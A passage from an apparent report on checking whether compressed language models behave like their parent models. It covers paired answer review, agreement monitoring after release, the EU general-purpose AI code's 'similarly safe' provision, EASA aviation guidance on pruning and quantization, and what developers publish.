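Reviewers should see the two answers in random order, without knowing which model wrote which, and rate how serious each error is. They should also read a sample of the parent's errors, because otherwise they can't tell whether the compressed model makes a new kind of mistake or the same kind on different items. Finally, they should check the 700 items that both models got wrong, because an answer may have gone from slightly wrong to dangerous without counting as a flip.

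After release, the developer can send a random sample of requests to both models and track how often they agree, which requires no labels. If the models normally agree on 94 percent of requests, a fall to 92.5 percent would be hard to distinguish from noise in one day's sample of 500 but would be clear after a week of such samples. A fall suggests that users are sending inputs the test set lacked. The agreement rate doesn't show which model is wrong, so people still have to read some of the disagreements. The developer should keep the original model ready to take over.

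### What European guidance asks for

The European Union's voluntary code for general-purpose AI has a provision that a developer could apply to a compressed version of an approved model. Its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, 2025) covers only the most advanced models, those with "systemic risk", so most small compressed models fall outside it. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Mistral as a signatory but not NVIDIA.

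The chapter allows a developer to classify a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model". The reference must either have been on the market before the chapter's publication or have completed the full risk assessment. The developer must also know enough about it, which the chapter assumes for the developer's own models. The new model then has to meet three conditions for each risk:

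- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the model could cause the harm.
- Its scores on relevant lightweight benchmarks are no higher than the reference model's, apart from a negligible margin or minor gains that don't materially raise the risk.
- No known difference in its design, abilities, tendencies or safeguards could be expected to increase the risk materially.

A model that qualifies is exempt from independent external evaluation, but its developer must still evaluate it internally and justify the classification in a report to the EU's AI Office.

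Compressed models will usually meet the benchmark condition, because compression tends to lower scores. But a less able model can also have weaker safeguards. The Low-Rank Clone of Qwen in UNICOMP was less able than its parent and refused fewer harmful requests. Under the code, that difference could disqualify a model only through the third condition, which covers known differences, and a developer who hadn't tested refusals after compression might not know of any. The chapter limits this problem by requiring internal tests of whether safeguards work and a safety margin for uncertainty. Its rules on similarly safe models don't mention pruning or distillation, and don't require a paired comparison of answers.

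Aviation guidance is more specific. In its concept paper on machine learning (Issue 2), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks applicants to document any optimization after training that may affect a model's behavior, such as pruning or quantization, and to assess its impact. Applicants set in advance how far the final model's outputs may differ from the trained model's. If an optimization changes behavior, they have to put it back through the checks used for the trained model. They then test the final model separately for performance, stability under small disturbances such as sensor noise, and robustness in adverse conditions such as snow or fog, including out-of-distribution cases.

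This covers much of the first, second and sixth steps of the protocol. EASA suggests that one way to show a model's properties have survived is to run the same test data and get the same results. In these objectives, it doesn't set numerical tolerances or ask for a retraining baseline. The objective on pruning doesn't mention distillation. Since a student is a newly trained model, it would presumably also have to meet all the requirements for training.

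These requirements are still changing. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that EASA had released a newer concept paper in June and had yet to respond to public comments on its first proposed AI rules, from November 2025. EASA describes the proposed rules as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation.

### What developers publish

Felicio describes the usual evaluation of a compressed language model as a set of benchmark scores before and after compression. Reports that also compare probabilities mostly give the KL divergence averaged over tokens, which is the hardest figure to compare across models and texts.

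Release documents can help with other parts of the protocol. NVIDIA's model card for the depth-pruned Minitron, for example, gives a developer enough detail to choose the right parent and avoid comparing a base model with an instruction-tuned one. But a developer can't tell from benchmark scores and a training description which answers changed. To show this, a release would have to include both models' answers to each test item, or at least the counts of losses and gains for each group, along with the same counts for a retrained or further-trained copy of the parent.

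Anyone can produce the paired answers when the weights of both models are public, as they are for Minitron and Llama 3.1. The baseline, an unpruned copy given the same further training, is harder for outsiders to produce because they would need the original training data and settings. Developers already have these, and training the baseline would take much less compute than training the parent again.
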